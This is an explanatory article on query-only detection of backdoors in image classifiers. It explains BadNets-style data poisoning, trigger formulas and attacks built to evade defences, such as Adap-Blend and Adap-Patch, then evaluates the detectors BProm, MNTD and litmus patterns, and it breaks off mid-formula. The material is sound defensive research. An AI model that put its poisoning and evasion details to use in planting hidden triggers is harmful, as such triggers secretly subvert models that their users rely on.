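# Detecting backdoors in models that can only be queried: visual prompting and related tests

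## What is a backdoor, and what can an inspector see through queries?

A backdoor, sometimes called a Trojan, is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. When the input contains a particular pattern or alteration, called the trigger, the model gives an answer that the attacker chose in advance. On every other input, the model performs as its owner expects. Researchers usually study backdoors in image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes.

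An inspector who has the training data or the weights (the numbers inside the model that training sets) can check them for tampering. Many people who depend on a model have neither and can only send it inputs and read its outputs. Query-only detection means looking for a backdoor using those outputs alone. One such test, visual prompting, adapts the suspect model to an unrelated task and treats failure on that task as a sign of tampering. Other tests send specially learned queries, search for the trigger, or alter individual inputs and compare the outputs.

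### How poisoned training data plants a backdoor

A classifier learns from labelled examples, so an attacker who controls some of them can teach it a second rule alongside the intended one. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, did this to a traffic-sign detector. Their data contained 8,612 images of American signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They copied some of the stop signs, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto each copy, relabelled the copies "speed limit" and trained the network on the mixture. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors across all the examples. The yellow square distinguishes the relabelled stop signs from the ordinary ones, so weights that respond to it reduce the error.

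The finished model classified 89.3% of clean test images correctly, against 90.0% for an honestly trained one. With the yellow square in place, it labelled 90.3% of stop signs as speed limits. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model output "speed limit" with 95% confidence. (They took the note off again afterwards.)

An ordinary accuracy test misses all this because none of the test pictures carries the trigger, so the second rule never applies. The buyer runs the model on a held-out set of labelled pictures and accepts it if its accuracy reaches an agreed figure. A loss of 0.7 points would not raise suspicion, and the buyer has no clean version of the model to compare it with. The average did hide a larger drop on speed-limit signs, where accuracy fell from 88.3% to 82.9% in the model with the yellow-square trigger,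 and to 76.3% in another model whose trigger was a picture of a bomb. A buyer with a good baseline for each class might have noticed that drop. The backdoors were better hidden in a parallel experiment on handwritten digits, where the error on clean images never rose by more than 0.17 points across 90 backdoored models.

*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) defines the attack success rate (ASR) in terms of the target class, which is the label the attacker wants. The ASR is the share of test images from outside that class that the model assigns to it once they carry the trigger. Images from the target class are excluded because, with ten equally common classes, a perfectly accurate model with no backdoor would otherwise have an ASR of 10%.

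The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker altered, and it can be tiny. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) backdoored a face-recognition model with an ASR above 90% using only about 50 poisoned pictures among some 600,000, or less than 0.01%. Someone who checked 1,000 of those pictures at random would find no poisoned ones about nine times in ten.

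### The trigger as a formula

Much of the detection literature writes the trigger in one standard form, which Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, set out as follows:

x' = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − α)t + αx)

Here x is the original image and x' the triggered one, and the formula applies to each pixel separately. The mask m is 1 where the trigger sits and 0 everywhere else, so it sets the trigger's shape and position. The pattern t gives the trigger's own pixel values, and the transparency α sets how much of the original image shows through. For example, if a dark pixel with x = 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 lies under a white trigger (t = 1) with α = 0.8 and m = 1, the first term is zero and the second gives 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, so the pixel becomes slightly lighter. At α = 0 it would turn fully white, and at m = 0 it would stay at 0.2.

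Papers use α differently. *Prompting the Unseen* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which proposed the visual-prompting test, uses the same formula but calls α "intensity", although a larger α makes the trigger fainter. Other authors swap the two weights, so their α = 0.2 produces the same pixel as α = 0.8 above.

A handful of attacks recur by name in the results on detection:

- The BadNets patch overwrites a small area with a fixed pattern, which means a small mask and α = 0. The yellow square is an example.
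- Blend mixes a faint picture into the whole image, so m is 1 everywhere. It comes from Chen and colleagues.
- WaNet adds nothing to the image and instead bends it slightly along a fixed warping field. When Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, asked people to tell triggered images from clean ones, they erred on 28% of them, against 3% to 8% for four earlier attacks.
- Sample-specific triggers differ from one image to the next. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, use an encoder network to hide a short string in each picture as faint noise, and the noise depends on the picture.
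- Clean-label poisoning leaves every label correct. The attacker puts the trigger only on pictures that already belong to the target class, and first distorts them a little so that they are hard to recognise. Without that step, Turner and colleagues found, the attack mostly fails, because the model can learn the class from the picture's content and has no use for the trigger. Attacks that change labels go by the name "dirty-label", the term in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025).
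- Adap-Blend is a disguised form of Blend. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, cut the trigger into 16 pieces, put a random half of them on each poisoned training image and leave half of those images correctly labelled. The whole trigger appears only at the time of attack.
- Adap-Patch applies the same idea to patches. Each poisoned training image gets one of four faint patches, and two thirds of the images keep their true labels. The attacker later shows two patches at full strength.

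The last two attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, are designed to evade a particular kind of defence. With most attacks, poisoned and clean training images of the target class form separate clusters in the model's internal activations, and a defender with the training data can delete the suspicious cluster. Qi and colleagues tried four such defences. The strongest removed at least 96% of the poisoned images in six standard attacks, but only 6.9% of Adap-Blend's and none of Adap-Patch's. The disguise made Adap-Blend less effective, with an ASR of 76.5%, while Adap-Patch reached 97.5%. These tests assume that the defender has the training set, so they don't show how well either attack evades detection through queries.

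WaNet and the sample-specific triggers do not fit the formula, because a warp has no pattern t and a sample-specific trigger has a new one for every image. An inspector who uses the formula to make practice backdoors therefore covers only some of the attacks that are possible. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest widening the range of practice attacks as new kinds appear.

Attacks also differ in which class they make the model assign to triggered images. An all-to-one backdoor sends every triggered input to a single target class. An all-to-all backdoor shifts each class to the next, so that a triggered 3 is classified as a 4. Gu and colleagues planted an all-to-all backdoor in a digit classifier, and it mislabelled more than 99% of triggered digits as intended. Their stop-sign attack was narrower than either type, with one source class and one target class. The distinction matters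 because several detectors look for a single class that inputs from all the others can easily be altered to reach, and an all-to-all backdoor need not create one.

### What a query returns

Hosted prediction services are the clearest case of query-only inspection, since the customer uploads an image and receives a result but never holds the model. Models built into devices are another case. Guo, Li and Liu (2021) argue in *AEVA* that on safety-critical platforms and cloud servers, an inspector often cannot obtain even the model's confidence scores. The literature also includes third-party model markets, such as BigML's, but the case for query-only inspection is weaker there. A buyer who downloads a model file has the weights and can use methods that need them. That buyer may still use queries for convenience, but they are necessary only where the market sells predictions and keeps the file.

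How much a single query reveals depends on the level of access. The table uses invented figures for one photograph of a stop sign.

| Level of access | What the inspector obtains | Detector that works at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (white-box) | The output, all internal activations and exact gradients | Neural Cleanse |
| Confidence vectors | stop 0.93, speed limit 0.05, warning 0.02 | Xu and colleagues; Huang and colleagues |
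| Labels only | stop | Guo and colleagues |

Neural Cleanse, a detector from 2019, reconstructs a candidate trigger for each class and checks whether any is abnormally small. It relies on gradients, which show how to change each pixel to raise the score of a chosen class. If the model returns confidence vectors, an inspector can estimate the gradients by making small changes to the image and measuring how the scores change. If it returns only labels, most small changes leave the label unchanged, and the inspector learns something only near the boundary between two classes. Access to the weights also provides evidence that no query returns. In the traffic-sign models, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was in the picture.

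Authors disagree about which of these levels count as "black-box". For Xu and colleagues, the term means that the inspector can query the model and receive a probability for each class. Their comparison of methods lists DeepInspect, another detector that reconstructs triggers, as black-box. Guo and colleagues reject that label because, they say, DeepInspect needs the model's parameters to train a separate generator network. They accept B3D, a detector that searches for the trigger through queries, as black-box but consider its need for confidence scores a drawback. They call their own setting "black-box hard-label". The term "black-box" is therefore a poor guide to whether a method would run on a given service, which depends largely on what the service returns for each query.

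An inspector usually needs more than the model's outputs. Every detector in the lower two rows of the table also needs some clean images, meaning images without a trigger. The amounts below are for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. The method of Guo and colleagues uses 40 clean images per class, or 400 in all. Xu and colleagues assume access to 2% of the training set, about 1,000 images. Huang and colleagues assume 1% to 10% of the test set, which is 100 to 1,000 images, along with a second, unrelated dataset. The inspector must also know the task, including what kind of image the model expects and what its classes mean. These requirements are easy to meet for a public traffic-sign model but might not be for a proprietary medical classifier, since suitable clean images could be as hard to obtain as the weights.

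### Models, inputs and training sets

Backdoor detection can be applied to a model, an input or a dataset. Model-level detection decides whether a model contains a backdoor. Input-level detection decides whether a particular input carries a trigger, usually while the model is in service. Dataset-level detection looks for poisoned examples in the training data, so an inspector who can only send queries can't use it. It also misses backdoors that an attacker plants by editing the weights directly, without changing the data. Huang and colleagues recommend a model-level check before any input-level one, because input-level detectors become unreliable when the model is clean.

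An inspector doing model-level detection usually has one suspect model and no collection of others known to be clean or backdoored. The common remedy is to train a number of small models, called shadow models, on the clean images at hand, some normally and some with deliberately planted backdoors. The inspector sends all of them the same queries and joins each model's confidence vectors into one list, so ten queries to a ten-class model give a list of 100 numbers. The inspector then trains a second classifier, the meta-classifier, to use these lists to tell the clean shadow models from the backdoored ones. Finally, the inspector sends the same queries to the suspect model and gives the resulting list to the meta-classifier, which classifies the model as clean or backdoored.

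Shadow models do not need to be good at their task. On CIFAR-10, the clean shadow models that Xu and colleagues trained reached 39.3% accuracy, while the clean models under inspection reached 61.3%. However, the difference between clean and backdoored outputs must carry over from the shadow models to the inspected model. The main uncertainty is whether it does when the attacker used a method the inspector never practised on.

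Researchers mostly grade detectors by AUROC and F1. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose a detector gives three backdoored models scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean models scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The backdoored model scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Some papers report AUROC as a percentage, but an AUROC of 89% does not mean that 89% of the detector's verdicts are right.

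F1 requires a cut-off. If the inspector flags every model that scores above 0.5, it flags three, two of which are backdoored, so precision is 2/3. It catches two of the three backdoored models, so recall is also 2/3. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is therefore 0.67. Lowering the cut-off to 0.35 catches the third backdoored model without adding a false alarm, which raises F1 to 0.86 but leaves the AUROC unchanged. F1 also depends on the mix of models. If there were nine clean models instead of three, with scores in the same proportions, F1 at the original cut-off would drop to 0.50 while the AUROC would stay at 0.89.

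## How does visual prompting become a test for backdoors?

Visual prompting gives a trained image classifier a new task without changing its weights. The user surrounds each new image with a border of adjustable pixels, trains those pixels, and reads the classifier's old labels as answers to the new task. People normally do this when they have a good model for one task and little data for another. Huang and colleagues turned it into a backdoor test, on the theory that a backdoored model adapts badly to a clean new task.

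### A photograph classifier that reads digits

Visual prompting grew out of model reprogramming, which began as an attack. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, warned that outsiders could use a company's hosted model for their own purposes, taking its computing power or running tasks that the company forbids. To show that this was possible, they took six classifiers built for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and made them read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. For one of the six, Inception V3, the procedure went as follows:

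1. Place the digit, which measures 28 × 28 pixels, in the centre of a 299 × 299 colour image, the size the network accepts.
2. Make every pixel outside the digit adjustable. That leaves 88,617 pixels with three colour values each, or 265,851 numbers. The same border goes around every digit.
3. Let the first ten ImageNet labels stand for the ten digits. The choice is arbitrary. When the researchers had the network count squares instead, "white shark" meant three and "ostrich" meant ten.
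4. Show the network labelled digits and adjust the border to raise the probability of the correct stand-in label. The loss for each digit is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it falls from 3.0 to 0.1 as the probability rises from 0.05 to 0.9. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

With the trained border, Inception V3 read 97.5% of test digits correctly. It managed 69.1% on the harder CIFAR-10 photographs.

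Huang and colleagues write the prompted model as

f_T = O ∘ f_S ∘ V

which reads from right to left. V resizes the new image and puts the border around it, f_S is the frozen source model, and O translates the source model's labels into labels for the new task. In the digit example, O is the fixed list that turns ten ImageNet labels into digits.

O can also pool several old labels. In *Model Reprogramming*, Chen (2022) gives the example of an ImageNet model that classifies maps of brain activity, with "tench", "goldfish" and "hammerhead" together standing for an autism diagnosis. The score for the diagnosis is the average of the three probabilities, so 0.30, 0.12 and 0.06 would give 0.16. O can instead be a small trained layer. Chen treats visual prompting as reprogramming in which both tasks use images, the new images are no larger than the old ones, and there are no more new classes than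 old ones.

A border can change how a deep network treats the picture inside it because the network is non-linear. Elsayed and colleagues point out that the output of a purely linear model is one sum over the digit's pixels plus another over the border's pixels. The second sum is the same for every digit, so the border can only make some classes more likely regardless of the digit. In a deep network, the border can also affect how later layers respond to the digit.

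The accuracy of visual prompting also depends on what the network learned earlier. When the researchers repeated the digit experiment on the same six architectures with random weights, five reached only 10% to 45% accuracy, although the sixth reached 93%. Even among the trained networks, accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 58.6% to 69.1%. An inspector who prompts a single suspect model and gets 60% therefore needs comparison models to judge whether that is low.

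Elsayed and colleagues had access to the weights, but reprogramming also works through queries. Chen describes an experiment that used only model outputs to adapt two commercial image-moderation services and a traffic-sign classifier built on a Microsoft service to several biomedical tasks. The experiment cost about 20 US dollars.

### Class subspace inconsistency

A classifier first converts an image into a list of numbers called features, then computes scores from them. The features are the coordinates of a point, and the points for images of one class mostly occupy one region, which Huang and colleagues call a class subspace. A good prompt changes the new images so that the points for each new class fall mostly inside a single region.

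A backdoor changes the layout of the regions, because the trigger has to move images of every other class into the target class. Huang and colleagues rely on the Neural Cleanse paper's claim that the target class of a backdoored model borders all the other classes. The classes of a clean dataset are not arranged this way, so the prompt has to match two differently shaped layouts. They call this mismatch "class subspace inconsistency" and predict that it lowers the prompted model's accuracy.

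For example, a clean model might have four class regions in a row, A, B, C and D, each touching only its neighbours. A prompt moves the images of one new class into region A, with some scatter. In the clean model, the stray images can only land in B. If a backdoor has stretched D until it also touches A, some of them land in D, and there are two kinds of error to avoid instead of one.

However, the hypothesis makes more sense as a claim about distance than about borders, with only a small change separating most images from the target class. ResNet18, the network in most of Huang and colleagues' experiments, computes its class scores as weighted sums of 512 features. With ten classes and that many features, almost any combination of scores is possible in principle, so any two classes can tie for first place somewhere in the space and share a border, whether or not the model has a backdoor.

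Even then, a backdoor won't necessarily lower prompted accuracy. The trigger is one particular change, so an image could be a single yellow square away from the target class and still be far from it in every direction that a useful prompt would take. Training also pushes the border towards patterns that raise accuracy on the new task, which doesn't favor reproducing the trigger. Prompted accuracy will fall only if the backdoor has disturbed the regions well beyond the path of the trigger.

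### The BProm procedure, step by step

Huang and colleagues call their test BProm. Suppose the suspect model classifies CIFAR-10 images and the new task is to classify STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes.

The inspector first trains M shadow models. Of these, n are clean and differ only in their random starting weights. The inspector trains each of the others on a copy of the clean images in which a fraction p has been poisoned using the mask-and-transparency formula. With 1,000 images and p = 10%, 100 images are altered. Changing the mask, pattern, transparency or target class creates a different backdoor.

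Huang and colleagues mostly use ten clean and ten backdoored shadow models, and the backdoors are all BadNets patches. They argue that one type of attack is enough because every all-to-one backdoor should distort the class regions in a similar way. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, have to train their detector on many kinds of trigger.

Next, the inspector learns a separate prompt for each shadow model on the STL-10 training images. This is routine because the inspector owns the shadow models and can use backpropagation, which works backwards from the loss to calculate how each border pixel affects it.

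#### Finding a prompt without gradients

The suspect model provides no gradients, so the inspector has to find its prompt by trial. Huang and colleagues suggest CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), a general method for minimising a quantity that one can measure but not differentiate. It treats the prompt as a list of d numbers and draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution around the current best guess. A step size sets how widely the candidates spread. A covariance matrix sets which pixels tend to change together. Each round works like this:

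1. Draw a batch of candidate prompts from the distribution.
2. Put each candidate around a set of training images, send the results to the suspect model and compute the loss from the confidence vectors.
3. Rank the candidates by loss and move the centre of the distribution to a weighted average of the best ones.
4. Stretch the distribution along the directions in which the best candidates lay. Increase the step size if recent moves all went the same way, and reduce it if they cancelled out.

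Suppose a prompt has two pixels, both at 0.5. If the three best candidates are (0.6, 0.7), (0.7, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.6), weighted equally, the new centre is about (0.63, 0.70). The distribution also stretches along the diagonal, so the next batch contains more candidates in which both pixels brighten together. The method uses only the ranking of the candidates, so it doesn't require access to the model's internals.

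The covariance matrix is hard to handle for large prompts because it has d(d + 1)/2 separate entries. If the inspector shrinks each STL-10 picture to 24 × 24 pixels and places it in a 32 × 32 input, the border has 448 pixels with three color values each, so d is 1,344 and the matrix has about 900,000 entries. The matrix would have about 35 billion entries for the border that Elsayed and colleagues put around their digits. An inspector of a model with large inputs would need a smaller prompt or a simplified version of the algorithm. Testing each candidate also takes one query per training image.

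BProm optimises the shadow models' prompts by backpropagation but the suspect model's prompt by a gradient-free search, which may stop at a worse solution. This difference could mislead the detector, because a clean suspect model with a badly optimised prompt would have low accuracy on the new task, which BProm treats as a sign of a backdoor. An inspector could check for this by prompting a few clean shadow models through queries alone and seeing whether the detector still classifies them as clean.

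#### From confidence vectors to a verdict

The inspector now picks q images from the STL-10 test set, puts the matching prompt around them and sends them to each prompted model. The confidence vectors that come back from a model form a single list:

v = f̄(x₁) ‖ f̄(x₂) ‖ … ‖ f̄(x_q)

Here f̄ is the prompted model and ‖ means "followed by". The result has q numbers for each class in the original task, so with q = 40, a ten-class model gives 400 numbers and a traffic-sign model with 43 classes gives 1,720. The paper does not state which q the experiments used.

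Every model must be given the same q images in the same order. Otherwise the 137th number might come from an image of a ship for one model and an image of a horse for another. BProm's pseudocode draws the images once, although a sentence in the text describes a fresh draw for each shadow model.

Huang and colleagues use a random forest of 10,000 decision trees as the meta-classifier. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no rules, such as whether the 137th number (class 7 on image 14, when there are ten classes) exceeds 0.4. The trees differ because each one learns from a random selection of the examples and the numbers, and the share of trees that vote "backdoored" can serve as a suspicion score. With 20 shadow models, the forest learns from 20 examples of 400 numbers each, and adding trees makes the vote steadier but can't make up for a lack of examples.

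The forest receives confidence vectors but not the correct STL-10 labels, so it does not measure prompted accuracy directly. It can use any regular difference between backdoored and clean models, such as unusually high confidence in one class. Huang and colleagues report near-perfect detection in most of their experiments. Such a result shows that backdoored and clean models behave differently when prompted, but it does not establish whether class subspace inconsistency is the reason.

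### What BProm takes for granted

BProm's design requires confidence vectors, both to compute the loss during the search and to build the list for the meta-classifier, but reprogramming itself can work with labels alone. In *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming*, Ye, Chen and Liu (2026) reprogrammed small networks to tell odd from even digits that lay on their side. The networks classified upright digits and returned only the predicted digit. The wrapper could rotate the image by a multiple of 90 degrees and assign "odd" or "even" freely to each of the ten outputs, and it reduced the error to 1% or less. This suggests that a label-only version of BProm is conceivable, although the search had only four rotations to try, and a border with hundreds of pixels would be much harder to train from labels alone.

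Training the shadow models also requires knowing the suspect model's task and having clean images from it. The second dataset is easier to get, since any public labeled dataset might do. But Chen's limit on the number of classes still applies. A three-class traffic-sign detector like the one Gu and colleagues backdoored could handle a new task with at most three classes, and the gap between clean and backdoored models might be smaller on such a simple task.

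Huang and colleagues describe the second dataset as unrelated to the first, but their main CIFAR-10 experiments use STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, including ships, horses and trucks. They ran further tests with SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, which fits that description better.

Finally, BProm assumes that the attacker uses an all-to-one backdoor, and its shadow models contain only backdoors of that kind. Huang and colleagues say that the method struggles with all-to-all backdoors, which they attribute to the attacker's greater control over how the feature space changes. This weakness also fits their hypothesis, since an all-to-all backdoor doesn't require any single class to be close to all the others. Clean-label attacks might be hard to detect for a similar reason, as they may disturb the class regions less.

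### An upper bound cannot show that a prompt will fail

Huang and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. It relies on a theorem by Yang, Tsai and Chen (2021) about the error of a reprogrammed model, which Chen restates as follows:

target error ≤ source error + 2√K · W₁

The target error is the average distance between the prompted model's confidence vector and the correct answer, written as a vector with 1 for the right class and 0 elsewhere. The source error is the same quantity for the original model on its original task, and K is the number of classes. The model's raw class scores for each image can be treated as a point. W₁, the Wasserstein-1 distance, is the smallest average distance that the points for prompted images would have to move to match the distribution of points for images from the original task. The theorem assumes that each new class corresponds to exactly one old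 class.

According to Huang and colleagues, class subspace inconsistency increases W₁ in a backdoored model, which leads to poor performance on the new task. But the theorem only gives an upper bound on the error, so a larger W₁ allows a larger error without guaranteeing one. Suppose that K = 10, so that 2√K is about 6.32, and that the source error is 0.1 for both models. If W₁ is 0.05 for a clean model and 0.15 for a backdoored one, the upper bounds on their errors are about 0.42 and 1.05. A clean model with an error of 0.40 and a backdoored model with an error of 0.20 would both be within these bounds, even though the backdoored model performs better.

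In practice, the bound may well be too loose to rule out any error, for clean and backdoored models alike. The distance between a confidence vector and the correct answer can never exceed √2, or about 1.41. With the figures above, the right-hand side passes that value as soon as W₁ exceeds 0.21, which is a small distance because raw class scores often differ by several units. Huang and colleagues report no measurements of W₁ that would show whether the bound is informative.

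Theorems of this kind are useful in the opposite direction, for showing that the prompted model must do well when the source error and W₁ are both small. Chen uses the result this way to explain why reprogramming succeeds. Ye and colleagues prove a different upper bound and state that it has the same limitation, since a large value is inconclusive even though a small value guarantees a small error.

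Their paper also contains an exact formula that would be a better starting point for a proof. It splits the extra error that remains with the best possible prompt and unlimited training data into two parts. One part arises when images from different new classes receive the same old label, since no relabelling can then tell them apart. The other arises when the old labels do separate the new classes but the permitted mapping O translates them wrongly. A proof that backdoors hurt prompting would have to show that they increase the sum of the two parts even for the best prompt. Ye and colleagues stress that success depends on whether the labels keep the new classes distinct. Close alignment with the original data guarantees a small error under certain conditions, but a poorly aligned prompt can also succeed.

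The second part, the output mapping, matters for BProm because Huang and colleagues did not train it in their experiments. In the odd-and-even experiment, a network with no backdoor reached a 1% error with free relabelling but stayed at 36% when the wrapper could only split the digits at a single cut-off, even with 3,200 training examples. BProm's shadow models are also limited by a fixed mapping, so the comparison between clean and backdoored models remains fair, but low accuracy alone can have causes other than tampering.

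A rival explanation of when reprogramming works does not involve class regions. *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails* (2021) examined 14 reprogramming tasks on three network architectures. As Chen summarises its analysis, success depends on whether the gradients for different images agree. All the images share one border, so if brightening a border pixel reduces the loss on one image and increases it equally on another, the effects cancel and training makes no progress with that pixel. If the effects have the same sign, they add up. On this account, a backdoored model whose gradients agree would be as easy to prompt as a clean one. A backdoor might well disturb the gradients, but that would be a different mechanism from the one Huang and colleagues propose.

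Some forms of reprogramming do work on backdoored models. *REFINE* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reprograms them to disable the backdoor. One network rewrites each incoming image, which disrupts any trigger, and a fixed rule reassigns the class labels. Chen, Shao and colleagues report that the model largely keeps its accuracy on clean images. Their setting is easier than BProm's, because the images come from the model's original task and a network that rewrites each image separately is far more flexible than one shared border. They also use an upper bound involving W₁ to infer that a larger distance will make the defence more effective. The same objection applies, because their bound allows the model's output to change more but does not force it to.

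Theory alone therefore does not settle whether a backdoor makes a model harder to prompt. A fair experiment would compare clean and backdoored models that have the same architecture and similar accuracy on their original task, using the same prompt search method for the same length of time.

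## Can a small set of learned queries tell a backdoored model from a clean one?

BProm has to search for a new prompt for every suspect model, which takes many queries. An inspector could instead prepare a few images that tend to expose backdoors, then send the same ones to every suspect. Xu and colleagues' detector, Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), does this with ten queries per suspect model. The images start as random noise, and the inspector adjusts them on shadow models until a meta-classifier can tell clean models from backdoored ones by their outputs.

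### Practising on many kinds of backdoor

The inspector does not know which trigger the attacker chose, so the shadow models should contain many different triggers. In what Xu and colleagues call "jumbo learning", the inspector draws a random mask, pattern, transparency, target class and poisoning rate for each backdoored shadow model, and poisons its training images accordingly.

For the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, one in five triggers covers the whole picture, with a transparency between 0.8 and 0.95. The rest are squares of 2 × 2 to 5 × 5 pixels, placed at random. A quarter of these squares are opaque, and the others have a transparency between 0.5 and 0.8. The pattern is random noise, and the poisoning rate is between 5% and 50%. One shadow model might therefore learn to label an image "ship" when a faint 3 × 3 square appears near the lower left corner, and another to label it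 "frog" when a light speckle covers the picture.

In the main experiments, the researchers trained 2,048 backdoored and 2,048 clean shadow models for each task, using 2% of the training data.

### Tuning the queries and the meta-classifier together

As in BProm, the inspector joins a model's confidence vectors into one list and passes it to the meta-classifier, here a small neural network with two layers. The difference is that the query images are adjustable too. Training looks for the images x₁ to x_k and the meta-classifier weights θ that minimise

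Σᵢ L( META( fᵢ(x₁) ‖ … ‖ fᵢ(x_k) ; θ ), bᵢ )

The sum runs over the shadow models fᵢ, and bᵢ is 1 if fᵢ is backdoored and 0 if it is clean. L is the same loss as in the digit-reading experiment, here applied to the probability the meta-classifier assigns to the correct verdict. With ten CIFAR-10 images, the inspector tunes 30,720 pixel values along with θ.

Backpropagation reaches the pixels by passing from the loss through the meta-classifier and then through each shadow model, which is possible because the inspector has all their weights. The suspect model is not part of the sum, and the inspector queries it only after the images are fixed, sending them and reading ten confidence vectors.

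Untuned random images gave an AUROC up to 30 percentage points lower than tuned ones. Xu and colleagues explain that backdoored and clean models behave alike on most inputs, so a random image is often uninformative. The tuned images for MNIST contained small local patterns, which they attribute to the many small triggers among the shadow models.

### Results, and backdoors outside the practice set

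The average AUROC was just above 0.97 across nine tests, four on image classifiers and the rest on models for speech, electricity records and film reviews. CIFAR-10 was among the harder tasks, with an AUROC of 0.9195 for patch triggers and 0.9545 for blended ones. Neural Cleanse, which needs the model's weights, reached only 0.54 and 0.57 on the same models.

However, the inspected CIFAR-10 models were only about 61% accurate on clean images, while good networks for this dataset exceed 90%. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well MNTD would work on models that someone might want to deploy. The attacker also generated triggers with much the same recipe as the inspector, using different random draws, so these two figures measure performance on familiar kinds of backdoor.

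Xu and colleagues then changed one thing at a time. The table gives the AUROC in each case.

| What changed | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (patch; blend) | 0.9977; 0.9999 | 0.9195; 0.9545 |
| Trigger shape: five new ones, such as a heart and a watermark | 0.9673 to 0.9993 | 0.8938 to 0.9757 |
| Goal: all-to-all instead of one target class | 0.9995 | 0.9862 |
| Method: backdoor added to a finished model | 0.9999 | 0.9887 |
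| Method: backdoor dormant until the user retrains the model | 0.9907 | 0.9278 |
| Shadow models trained on a similar but different dataset (patch; blend) | 0.9882; 0.9957 | 0.8341; 0.9378 |

The detector held up well overall. Its performance fell most with the different dataset. For that test, the researchers matched ten classes from another photograph collection to those of CIFAR-10 by hand, using camels and rockets because the collection had no horses or aeroplanes. Performance also fell when the suspect models had an unfamiliar architecture. In a test on telling dogs from cats, with five architectures for the shadow models and a sixth for the suspects, the AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.90. These figures are rough because the test used only 64 shadow models per architecture and 32 suspects at a time.

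All the new triggers in the table are still fixed patterns placed on an image. None warps the image, as WaNet's does, or changes from picture to picture. That MNTD detects an unfamiliar heart shape is weak evidence that it would detect triggers of either kind.

The variety of practice backdoors mattered a lot. Xu and colleagues also tried a one-class version, which trains only on clean shadow models and flags any suspect model that differs from them. It reached 0.9998 on one of the electricity tests but only 0.64 and 0.74 on CIFAR-10, and did no better than chance on blended MNIST triggers. They don't explain why the results were so uneven. One plausible reason is that clean models differ from one another in many ways, and without backdoored examples the detector cannot learn which differences indicate a backdoor.

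BProm and MNTD handle unfamiliar attacks in nearly opposite ways. BProm's shadow models contain a single attack, and it relies on one predicted side effect, disturbed class regions, to detect others. MNTD assumes no particular side effect and learns from many examples what backdoored outputs look like. The difference shows with all-to-all backdoors, which BProm has trouble detecting but MNTD detected on CIFAR-10 even more reliably than the single-target patches it was trained on. But MNTD has no theoretical basis for detecting a new attack whose traces are unlike any in its training set.

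BProm also needs far fewer shadow models than MNTD, though the BProm paper understates the gap by giving MNTD's number as 256. Xu and colleagues did get good results with 256 (128 clean and 128 backdoored), but the AUROC was still rising as they added more, and their main setup used 4,096. BProm usually uses 20, about a thirteenth of the smaller number and a two-hundredth of the larger.

### Litmus patterns and single pixels

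*Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2019) uses almost the same design. It tunes a handful of images and a classifier together on clean and backdoored models. The classifier is simpler, and the loss has an extra term that keeps the patterns smooth by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels.

The method uses logits, the raw class scores a network computes before converting them to probabilities. A service that returns precise probabilities provides nearly the same information, because their logarithms equal the logits up to a constant.

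The researchers trained between 1,000 and 2,000 networks for each test. Each backdoor used one of 20 hand-made triggers to make a network misclassify images from one source class as one target class. The researchers used ten triggers for training and the other ten for testing. With ten patterns, the AUROC was about 1.00 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 0.90 or 0.96 on German traffic signs, depending on the architecture. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it was 0.92 with ten patterns and 0.94 with five.

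Kolouri and colleagues tested random images to measure how much the tuning helped. On MNIST, a single random image scored 0.94, the same as a single tuned one. On CIFAR-10, random images never scored above 0.68, while five tuned patterns scored 0.99. The MNIST backdoors were unusually strong by default, with one poisoned image for every two clean ones. When they cut that ratio to 1%, accuracy stayed above 95% with five tuned patterns but fell to almost 60% with random noise.

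Their explanation is that each pattern becomes a collage of many triggers, so a backdoored model is likely to react to some part of it. If so, the patterns should work less well on triggers unlike any they were tuned on, and a test on traffic signs fits this. Patterns tuned on 7 × 7 triggers detected 5 × 5 triggers with an AUROC of 0.83, and the reverse gave 0.80. When the sizes matched, five patterns had reached 0.88 on one architecture and 0.96 on the other.

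Kolouri and colleagues can inspect a model without access to its training data, which they count as an advantage. But the inspector first needs hundreds of clean and backdoored models for the same task, and in the experiments these were trained on the benchmark datasets. MNTD's 2% allowance is more realistic for an inspector who never had the data.

A third method does without learned queries and learns only how to read the answers. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *One-Pixel Signature*, start from a black image and change one pixel at a time. For each pixel (i, j) and each class k, they record

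S_k(i, j) = max over v of p(k | I with pixel (i, j) set to v)

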